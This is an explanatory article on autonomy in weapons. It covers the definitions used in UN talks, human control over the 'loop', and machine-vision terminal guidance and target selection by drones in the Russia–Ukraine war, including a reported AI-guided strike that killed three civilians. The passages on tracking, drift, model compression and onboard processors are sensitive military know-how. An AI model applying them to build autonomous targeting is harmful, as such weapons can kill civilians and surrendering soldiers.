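# Machine learning, swarming and human-machine teaming in autonomous weapons

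## What autonomy in a weapon means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly against missiles, ships and radars. Interest in them has grown because software that learns to recognise objects from examples now runs on processors small enough for a cheap drone, and because the war in Ukraine has given armies reasons to want it. For more than a decade, governments have discussed rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

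Philosophers call people autonomous if they make genuine choices and can answer for them. Engineers use the word for a machine that carries out a task without step-by-step human direction. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft, November 2026), Lundgren and Wood argue that only the engineering sense fits weapons, because machines execute processes and make no decisions in a moral or legal sense. A weapon "selects" a target when its program marks one object for attack and passes over the others. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy in the engineering sense as a spectrum. The degree of autonomy can also differ between tasks within the same weapon.

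### The six functions of an attack

Soldiers speak of a "kill chain", the sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target, as CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, explains it. One common version runs find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For drones it helps to count the flight itself, which gives six functions:

- navigate: bring the weapon to the area and keep it on course;
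- search: scan the area for possible targets;
- identify: establish what an object is;
- select: settle which object to attack;
- engage: apply force to it, including the final approach;
- assess: check the result.

For example, a pilot might fly a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, watching live video from its camera in goggles. The pilot follows a road towards a tree line (navigate) and looks along the edge of the wood (search). Two shapes under the branches could be armoured vehicles, wrecks or tractors, and the pilot judges that they are enemy vehicles (identify). The pilot chooses the nearer one (select) and flies into it (engage). The video cuts out on impact, so a second crew checks the damage with an observation drone (assess). People perform all six functions, and the quadcopter only adjusts its motors to keep itself level.

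Terminal guidance software would let the quadcopter track an object the pilot has marked and steer the last stretch alone. This moves part of one function, engage, to the machine. With different software, the same quadcopter could fly to a given area, compare what its camera sees with a list of vehicle types and dive at the first match. Only this third version is an autonomous weapon system, although the airframe and the charge are identical in all three.

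For this reason Lundgren and Wood, following earlier work by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, describe individual functions as autonomous rather than whole vehicles. They also argue that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than one that finds the target and then hands it to a person to track. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. Most of the systems they called autonomous did not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

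### What the definitions include

The most cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and covers a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) presents this alongside the definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, which covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention".

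Both definitions depend on the same two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. A machine that navigates, searches and assesses by itself falls outside both definitions if a person picks the target and orders the attack. The American definition covers weapons that can perform the two functions by themselves, and it expressly includes those a supervisor can override. The ICRC describes what a weapon does, so on a literal reading it is less clear whether its definition covers a gun with an automatic mode that the crew keeps switched off.

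The 2012 edition of the Directive referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 edition refers only to an "operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the 2023 edition also defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not allow one machine to supervise another. The American definition also does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the CCW talks, explained that the issue is people's reliance on the weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated its reasoning.

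The word "select" is the hard part to interpret. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. Sari notes that selection could include the operator's choice of category, in which case a person did part of it, or it could mean only picking out this particular vehicle, in which case the machine did all of it.

The Directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The chair of the CCW expert group drew a similar line in September 2026, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Under this distinction, people have chosen the target if the attackers themselves identified a particular formation, but not if they specified a class of targets and the system determines which objects within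 it to attack. Sari concludes that definitions should focus on how operator and system divide the work. This seems right, since people still take part in target selection when they describe a kind of vehicle instead of choosing a particular one.

States at the CCW have also disagreed about what "identify" means. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report on the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recorded that some understood it as drawing up a target profile and others as matching an object to an existing profile. Under the first meaning, the definition would have covered few weapons, if any, because few, if any, write their own profiles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, kept "identify" beside "select" and "engage" and added that a weapon still meets the definition when a person sets the parameters of the target. The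 Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that includes a definition.

Some definitions require much more. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition of this kind seems designed to support that denial. They also reject academic definitions that require a weapon to alter its own internal rules while in use. They argue that nobody could test such a weapon properly, so no state could lawfully field it, and the definition alone would decide whether autonomous weapons are legal.

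They criticize the common definition nearly as strongly. Read literally, it includes landmines, combat dogs and even soldiers, and arguably a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda, but it excludes a broken autonomous weapon. They propose a base definition that covers only machine-based weapons and what those weapons do when working properly. Writers then add labels as needed to specify which functions are autonomous and to what level, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon operates in a swarm. The base definition alone excludes little, and a landmine arguably still meets it. The labels are more useful, especially the one that specifies which functions are autonomous.

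### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's control over the "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to attacking it. Bonnie Docherty set out three levels of control in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, which Surf Wiki summarises. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack. A person *on the loop* watches the weapon act by itself and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, no one can intervene.

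A pilot flying a quadcopter is in the loop. A crew that watches an automatic gun, ready to switch it off, is on the loop, and the gun is still an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. A person who lays a landmine is out of the loop once it is laid.

Writers do not always keep to these meanings. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as "human-in-the-loop" and explains that operators can override autonomous functions, but a person who can override is on the loop. CSIS also reports that people kept the engagement decision, which would put them in the loop. The difference is whether a person must act for an attack to go ahead or must act to stop it.

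The level of human control over a weapon can also change during a single flight. If a drone's supervisor is on the loop and the radio link fails, the supervisor is then out of the loop, unless the drone is programmed to break off the attack. A person who has two seconds to stop an attack is at least nominally on the loop, and the dispute over meaningful human control centers on whether that is enough.

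### Older weapons with fixed rules

Autonomy in a weapon does not require machine learning. German and American forces first used acoustic homing torpedoes in 1943. Underwater microphones in the torpedo picked up the noise of a ship's propellers, and a circuit turned the rudder towards the side where the sound was stronger. The crew chose when and in which direction to fire, and the torpedo then steered towards any sound that was loud enough. Allied escorts soon began towing noisemakers, which could attract the torpedo just as a ship's propellers did.

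The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at short range. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, during an engagement the Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. Its radar measures where an object is and how it is moving, and a program checks those measurements against criteria that engineers wrote in advance.

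The Israeli Harpy is a drone that attacks by crashing into its target and exploding. It flies to an area set before launch and circles there while a receiver scans for radar signals. When a signal matches one on its stored list, the drone dives at the source.

| Function | Remotely flown drone | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Ship's crew | Machine, within an area set by people |
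| Search | Pilot | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Pilot | Machine, from movement on radar | Machine, from the radar signal |
| Select | Pilot | Machine | Machine |
| Engage | Pilot | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Crew of a second drone | Machine | People, afterwards |

These weapons carried out nearly the whole chain themselves, so autonomy in attack is not new. Most armed forces found them acceptable because they had to recognise so little. A working air-defence radar broadcasts a signal that hardly anything else produces, and few other things resemble a missile closing on a ship at high speed, so one or two measurements are enough to write a rule for identifying either. Open sea and sky also contain little that could confuse a sensor. Sari makes a similar point about the law, noting that the targets were military objectives by nature, in places where civilians were mostly absent.

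The rules were narrow for the same reason. A Harpy has nothing to home in on if the crew switches off its radar. It also cannot attack a truck, and adding a few more rules would not change that, because a truck emits no signal that distinguishes it from other trucks on the road.

### Behaviour set by example

A camera records a truck as a grid of numbers, one or more for each point of the image. Those numbers change greatly when the truck turns, drives into shade or is hidden under a net. Programmers tried for decades to write rules that would hold through such changes, with limited success. Machine learning instead sets a program's behaviour by training it on examples or through trials.

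The program is usually a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first layer processes the image, each later layer processes the outputs of the one before it, and the last produces a score for each class, such as 0.87 for "truck" and 0.06 for "tank". The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. In training, a computer runs an image through the network, compares the scores with the label a person gave the image, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more images, often millions of times.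 Reinforcement learning, which engineers use to teach flight and manoeuvre, replaces the labels with a reward for success in repeated trials, usually in simulation.

After training, engineers normally freeze the network's weights and copy them to the weapon, so the deployed network no longer learns. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept learning in the field would almost certainly be untestable. In its December 2025 draft, the CCW group asked states to ensure that real-time machine learning cannot significantly modify a mission's parameters without human intervention.

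People still decide how high a score must be before the program treats an object as a truck. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but causes the program to miss more real trucks. No person has written the rule for identifying a truck, however. It is spread over thousands or millions of weights, and an engineer who reads them will not find a statement such as "trucks have wheels". The network may have relied on something that often appeared with trucks in the training images, such as a muddy road. When the conditions of use differ from the training data (distribution shift), its accuracy can fall without any outward sign.

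"Artificial intelligence" is the broader and vaguer term. Hepworth and colleagues call it an umbrella term for many techniques, including machine vision and language models. A weapon can have autonomy in targeting without AI, or AI without that autonomy. The Phalanx selects targets by written rules, while a drone may use a neural network only to navigate and leave all targeting to its pilot. AI makes targeting autonomous when a learned classifier takes over the "identify" and "select" functions. Sari expects this to lead to autonomous targeting of more kinds of objects in more kinds of places, including places where civilians live.

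### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Two pressures have pushed armies toward autonomy, and the war in Ukraine shows both. One is electronic warfare, which jams or deceives an enemy's radio links and satellite navigation. A remotely flown drone needs a radio link to send video to the pilot and receive commands. A jammer near the target drowns out that link with noise, often in the last seconds of the approach, when the pilot needs it most. A drone that can finish the approach by itself doesn't need the link then.

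The other pressure is a shortage of people. CSIS reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, while Russia's army outnumbered its own and it had too little time to train soldiers. Taking soldiers off the battlefield does not solve this, because remotely controlled machines still need operators. When Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, they used dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. Manufacturers and officers told CSIS that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had taken extensive practice. These features shorten training, but each drone may still need its own operator.

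Jamming and the shortage of operators are reasons to automate different functions. Jamming is a reason to have the drone itself handle navigation and the final approach, though a person can still choose the target before the link is lost. The shortage of operators is a reason to automate more, because one person can direct many drones at once only if the drones also do some of the searching and identifying, and eventually perhaps the selecting. Ukraine had barely started on either kind of automation in 2024, when its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the number it built that year.

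## Machine vision that finds and follows a target

Most drones that armies call AI-enabled use machine vision only for terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last few hundred metres of a flight after a pilot has chosen the target. Similar software can also point out possible targets to a pilot, or let a drone search an area and attack an object that matches a stored class. There is plenty of evidence from Ukraine that terminal guidance works, though much of it comes from people who make or use the systems. There is less evidence that drones now choose targets by themselves.

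### One attack, from camera to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. The drone came from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that adds a camera and a small computer to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap drones that a pilot flies by live video. An employee drove a car along a dirt road. The pilot flew towards it, selected it on his monitor, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew to the car by itself.

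In an attack like this, the camera takes many images a second. Detection software examines each image and draws a box around any region that resembles something in its training data. Classification software gives each box a label and a score. One neural network often does both. The Fourth Law trained its network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, according to the company's head of testing.

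The pilot then decides what to attack. In a demonstration for CSIS of an earlier version, the pilot flipped a single switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software took over the flying.

From this point the software only has to find the same patch of image in each new frame, and no longer needs to identify the object as a truck. It searches near the last position for the closest match, using the object's recent movement to predict where that will be. In The Fourth Law's system, one algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline, because the truck grows and changes shape on the screen as the drone gets closer. If a program never updates its stored patch, it will eventually fail to find a match, but if it updates the patch on every frame, small errors can accumulate until the tracking box slides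 off the truck and onto the wall behind it, which engineers call drift.

The pilot has to lock on before the radio link fails. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can also block the signal. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres to its target in 18 seconds.

While the link holds, the pilot may still be able to intervene. One widely used Ukrainian system lets pilots nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person chose the target.

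### Following, suggesting and choosing

A drone that can only follow a target needs a pilot to find one first. Software that suggests targets also does part of the searching and identifying. Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic account of such a system, which draws a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not have seen. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on that CSIS describes, also detects objects from about a kilometre away and sorts them into classes that range from tanks and infantry to civilian cars and minivans.

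When software suggests targets, the pilot still selects the target, but the suggestions influence the choice. The pilot may never notice objects that the network misses, and the objects it detects are already boxed and labelled. Pilots may accept these labels without checking them properly, a tendency known as automation bias, and checking is harder when they have only seconds to look.

A drone is an autonomous weapon system only if it selects its own target, within an area and classes of object that people have set. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the goal is for a soldier to press a button in a phone app and for the drone to find the target, drop its explosives, assess the damage and fly home.

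A weapon that suggests targets to a person and one that chooses them itself can use the same camera, computer and neural network. The only difference may be whether the program waits for a person to confirm the target, which is hard to establish from wreckage after an attack.

### Where the hit rates come from

Flying an FPV drone into a vehicle by hand is difficult. Video can lag by two or three seconds, jamming interrupts it, and it is hard to keep the drone lined up with a vehicle crossing its path. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. According to the same study, automatic guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

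These figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. CSIS did not derive them from a count of launches and hits, and some of the companies sell the technology. CSIS summarises the change as three to four times more successful strikes, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. A starting rate of 10 percent would make the improvement seven- or eightfold. The gain over a highly skilled pilot is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. If the numbers are roughly right, terminal guidance helps average pilots most.

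The success rate also depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Jamming can bring down a drone before it gets close enough to lock on, and leaving out such losses would make the success rate look much better.

CSIS also reports that crews can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine. If each launch succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p launches on average, so eight or nine launches imply a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, and a 75 percent rate implies 1.3 launches. The two claims are consistent, but they come from the same study, so neither independently confirms the other.

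The Fourth Law has claimed that its guidance improves results by "up to four times", but this is the maker's best-case figure, not an average. The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, has reportedly made 1,000 combat flights, but that count does not show how many ended in a hit. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee as able to pick out a target, lock on and fly to impact, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone chose the target, or only that it kept going after its link to the pilot failed.

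There is also evidence that machine vision has failed in combat. The Lancet-3, a Russian drone that circles an area before diving at a target, was among the first drones in the war to use it, from mid to late 2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) collects reports that the Lancet's automatic lock-on malfunctioned that winter. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The cause is not clear from the footage, though drift would look like this. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets. Armies choose which footage to release, so it cannot be used to estimate a hit rate.

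Ukrainian developers had trouble too. In the summer of 2024, the head of one drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms. In May 2025, a manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. Quadcopters had difficulty following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different cameras and software, but then the average is of little use for judging a particular product.

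The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) notes that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems earlier in the war and that not all of the systems worked. Azhnyuk, a leading seller, told the magazine in the fifth year of the war that the industry needs standard benchmarks for performance in battle, so buyers probably still lack a reliable way to compare hit rates.

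### A cable instead of a radio link

While machine vision remained unreliable, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones as a simpler answer to jamming. These drones unroll a thin glass cable behind them as they fly. Video and commands travel along the cable as light, so radio jammers cannot disrupt them. Weapons have been guided by wire for decades. From mid-2024 Russian forces used fibre-optic drones for precise strikes on armoured equipment, and the Institute for the Study of War attributes the drones' spread partly to a design simple enough to mass-produce. A year later, Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

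The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. But it lets the pilot see the target and steer until impact, so it defeats radio jamming without moving any of the six functions to a machine. Every drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight, so an army short of pilots has a reason to keep developing machine vision even when it has plenty of cable.

### From "not here yet" to mid-range strikes

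Ukraine now uses AI for terminal guidance on a large scale. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature, but for terminal guidance that judgement is out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range quadcopters got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and that fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. Since spring 2026 the middle-strike drones have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and machine vision systems were in use on the front line.

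Machine vision works better against supply convoys than against infantry positions, because a truck on an open road stands out from its background in a way that a vehicle under trees may not. The manufacturer who called machine vision raw in May 2025 had already made an exception for fixed-wing drones on longer flights, saying that terminal guidance normally worked on them.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, says Russian forces already extensively use new versions of the Geran and Molniya strike drones that recognise targets and steer onto them automatically. VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran* reports a similar warning from a Ukrainian air force commander about the jet-powered Geran-4. It also reports that a single jet-powered Geran hit a railway locomotive in the Odesa region in late September 2026.

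It is less clear how many strikes now depend on this software. Azhnyuk told Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that Ukraine would build over 7 million FPV drones that year, and dozens of Ukrainian units use his company's guided model. Neither number gives the share of attacks in which software steered the final approach. Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem and that the middle-strike drones may prove decisive. The spread of these drones gives the first claim some support, but the second is a forecast.

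Machines have progressed more slowly at choosing targets than at following them. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (April 2026) drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that no weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a human pilot. But a Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that both sides already have this capability and do not use it widely. The two statements are easier to reconcile if "exist" means that soldiers can rely on the weapon. Another developer said everyone was experimenting but nobody had solved the problems of reliability and identification.

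### Have drones chosen human targets alone?

Reports of drones that kill by themselves often confuse whether software selected the target with whether the target was a person. The best-documented case shows why these questions should be kept separate. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team believe people programmed the drone to fly to that station and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

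Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found a commercial minicomputer. Its unencrypted contents included images of the terrain along the route and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone would attack.

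Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone selected its target autonomously, since a drone without them can also fly a programmed route. The code is stronger evidence, but the public account of it comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its minicomputer, but this does not establish what the software did. The photographs were of two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the original New York Times article.

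Autonomous selection is the more likely explanation, though outsiders have not confirmed it. But the software probably did not select the people who died. Operators chose the petrol station and the software chose an object within it, so the case is also part of the dispute over what "select" means.

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In that mode, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The article qualifies the claim with "if confirmed", and the report emerged about two years after the alleged test.

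Other accounts describe drones that can select targets, but don't establish that the drones selected people. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator authorising the strike. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency has described a Russian model, the V2U, in similar terms, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from attacks by these systems.

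Some reports that seem to describe drones finding their own targets are about terminal guidance. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), for instance, summarises a New York Times account of drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own once a pilot has marked the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* distinguishes the two. It states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock on automatically and continue after losing contact with an operator, but attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some search for and choose targets themselves.

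Both armies have therefore very probably tested drones that choose among objects. The claim that a drone has chosen a person as a target without human involvement still depends on an unconfirmed report.

### Why recognition fails

Distance is one of the most basic problems. A Ukrainian programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable once a target covers only a few pixels. For example, if a camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, the image spans a kilometre at a distance of 500 metres. Each pixel then covers about 1.6 metres, so a seven-metre vehicle is four or five pixels long. At 100 metres the same vehicle is 22 pixels long. A zoom lens makes the vehicle appear larger but shows less of the surroundings, which slows the search.

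Fog, smoke and darkness remove the contrast that both detection and tracking depend on. If smoke hides a vehicle for two seconds, the tracking program can keep steering towards the vehicle's predicted position, but it may lock onto another object that resembles the stored image patch. Thermal cameras help at night, though good ones are expensive for a drone that flies only once.

Both sides also use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, but also reports that AI software can counter them. A network trained on many images of one type of inflatable tank may distinguish it from a real tank better than a tired pilot can, until the enemy changes the design. This is one reason developers have to keep retraining their models.

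Decoys and disguises are a deliberate form of distribution shift. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse software that relies on stored images. A person would still recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have begun hanging plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from drone cameras, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026). Distribution shift also happens unintentionally. A network trained on too little winter footage may fail after the first snowfall.

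Performance figures need careful reading for the same reason. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and he showed images in which vehicles had scores of up to 90 percent. The network produces these scores itself, and a score of 90 percent can be read as being right nine times in ten only if someone has checked this on similar images. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, his side's AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

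According to Tsvok, Ukraine's battlefield video system detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. These figures don't show how often the system mistakes other things for enemy hardware.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose that a drone searches an area in which 1 object in 1,000 is a valid target. Its detector catches 95 percent of valid targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Among 100,000 objects:

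- 100 are valid targets, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them;
- of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 9 percent.

The general formula, with a "base rate" for the share of objects that are valid targets, is:

share of correct alarms = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Catching more targets hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every one would be right in only 9.1 percent of its alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the share of correct alarms to 49 percent, but usually at the cost of missing more real targets. The proportion of valid targets among the objects present matters even more. If 1 object in 10 is a valid target, the original detector is right in 91 percent of its alarms. The same software could therefore perform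 well on a military supply road and very badly in a town.

Checking more frames does not necessarily correct a misidentification, because the frames are not independent checks. A tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle from one angle will probably still resemble one in the next 20 frames.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the degree of autonomy. When a drone only follows a marked target, a person has already picked out the object, so the detector's false alarms elsewhere in the image matter little. When the software suggests targets, a false alarm wastes the pilot's time, and it becomes dangerous if the pilot stops checking. In the example, a drone that chose its own target and attacked the first object it flagged would hit something other than a valid target about nine times in ten. Limiting the search to a small area with many military vehicles and few other objects would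 reduce this risk, but people have to know what is in the area before launch, and that can change during the flight.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

The example rests on the assumption that an object either is or is not a valid target, and that a camera could in principle show which. This is mostly reasonable for a tank, which is a military object by design. Recognising one correctly therefore answers much of the question of whether an attack is lawful, although the attacker must still consider any civilians nearby.

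Whether it is lawful to attack a person depends on what that person is doing and what has happened to them. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy combatants, and on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. They forbid attacks on other civilians, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A network can learn to label a shape "person", or perhaps "person with rifle", but shape does not reliably show which of these legal categories a person belongs to.

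The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that automatically detect and track people. Its representative told the BBC in late 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform, and that the company had not given the guns an automatic firing option because of the danger to its own side. He said the company could enable one but first needed more experience of when this would be safe.

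Wounds and surrender are even harder to recognise. A soldier lying motionless could be wounded, hiding or taking aim. Raised hands are a clearer sign, but with the illustrative camera above, a person 100 metres away is only one or two pixels wide. Images of people surrendering to drones are also likely to be much scarcer than images of vehicles, so it is harder to train and test a network on them. If a soldier drops a rifle after the drone has locked on, a program that only tracks the same patch of image will continue the attack.

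Some vehicles pose a similar problem. A network may correctly label a minivan that could be carrying soldiers or a family. Software that attacks all minivans would attack it in either case.

Human pilots also make mistakes, and some may attack people they can see surrendering. But in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner argues that a pilot can hesitate or break off at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Kramer reports the opposing argument that weapons with AI could be safer than unguided bombs and ordinary shells, which have no check on what they hit.

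The strength of that argument depends on what the software does. A weapon that aborts its attack when it cannot find the tank its crew aimed at could well spare people whom a shell would kill. But software that searches an area for people to attack has to be compared with a pilot doing the same search, who can at least consider whether the soldier on the screen is trying to surrender.

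## Small processors, navigation without satellites and combat data

In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles could already navigate without satellites. They compared the height of the ground below with a stored profile, and near the target some versions also matched camera images to stored pictures. But each missile cost around a million dollars. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Steckler (2026) argues that drones in Ukraine build on concepts American weapons have used for decades and that the biggest change is in scale and cost. The Fourth Law, for example, sells its guidance module for $300.

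### Running a trained network on board

Training a neural network takes far more computing than running it. To run it, a processor passes an image through the layers once. Training adds a calculation back through the layers to adjust the weights, which takes roughly twice as much work again, and the computer does all this for every image in the collection, many times over:

training work ≈ 3 × work per image × number of images × passes through the collection

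Suppose a network needs 10 billion operations to process an image, and engineers train it 100 times on each of a million images. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so the total is about 3 billion billion operations, or 300 million times as many as running the network once. A small processor that performs a trillion operations a second could process an image in a hundredth of a second but would need about 35 days for the training. Training also takes much more memory, because the computer has to keep results from every layer until it has worked back through them. Developers therefore train networks on large computers, not on the drone.

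Engineers can also make the network smaller. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter, usually with a small loss of accuracy. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The companies often sell the result as a module smaller than a bar of soap, with a chip, software and sometimes a camera. The same module can go into a small quadcopter, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground robot.

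The processor also has to keep up with the video. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a camera that takes 30 frames a second travels just under a metre between frames. If the processor can handle only five frames a second, the drone travels 5.6 metres between results. A faster processor usually draws more power and gives off more heat, and any extra weight shortens a small drone's flight.

According to Steckler, the best object detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory. He doesn't specify the measure, so the figure doesn't show how many more targets they miss. Models that reason about a scene are far too slow for combat. Britain and Ukraine plan to explore low-power AI chips for drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), but the project is at an early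 stage. For now, Russian and Ukrainian drones use Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia obtains through grey-market suppliers.

### Finding the way from pictures

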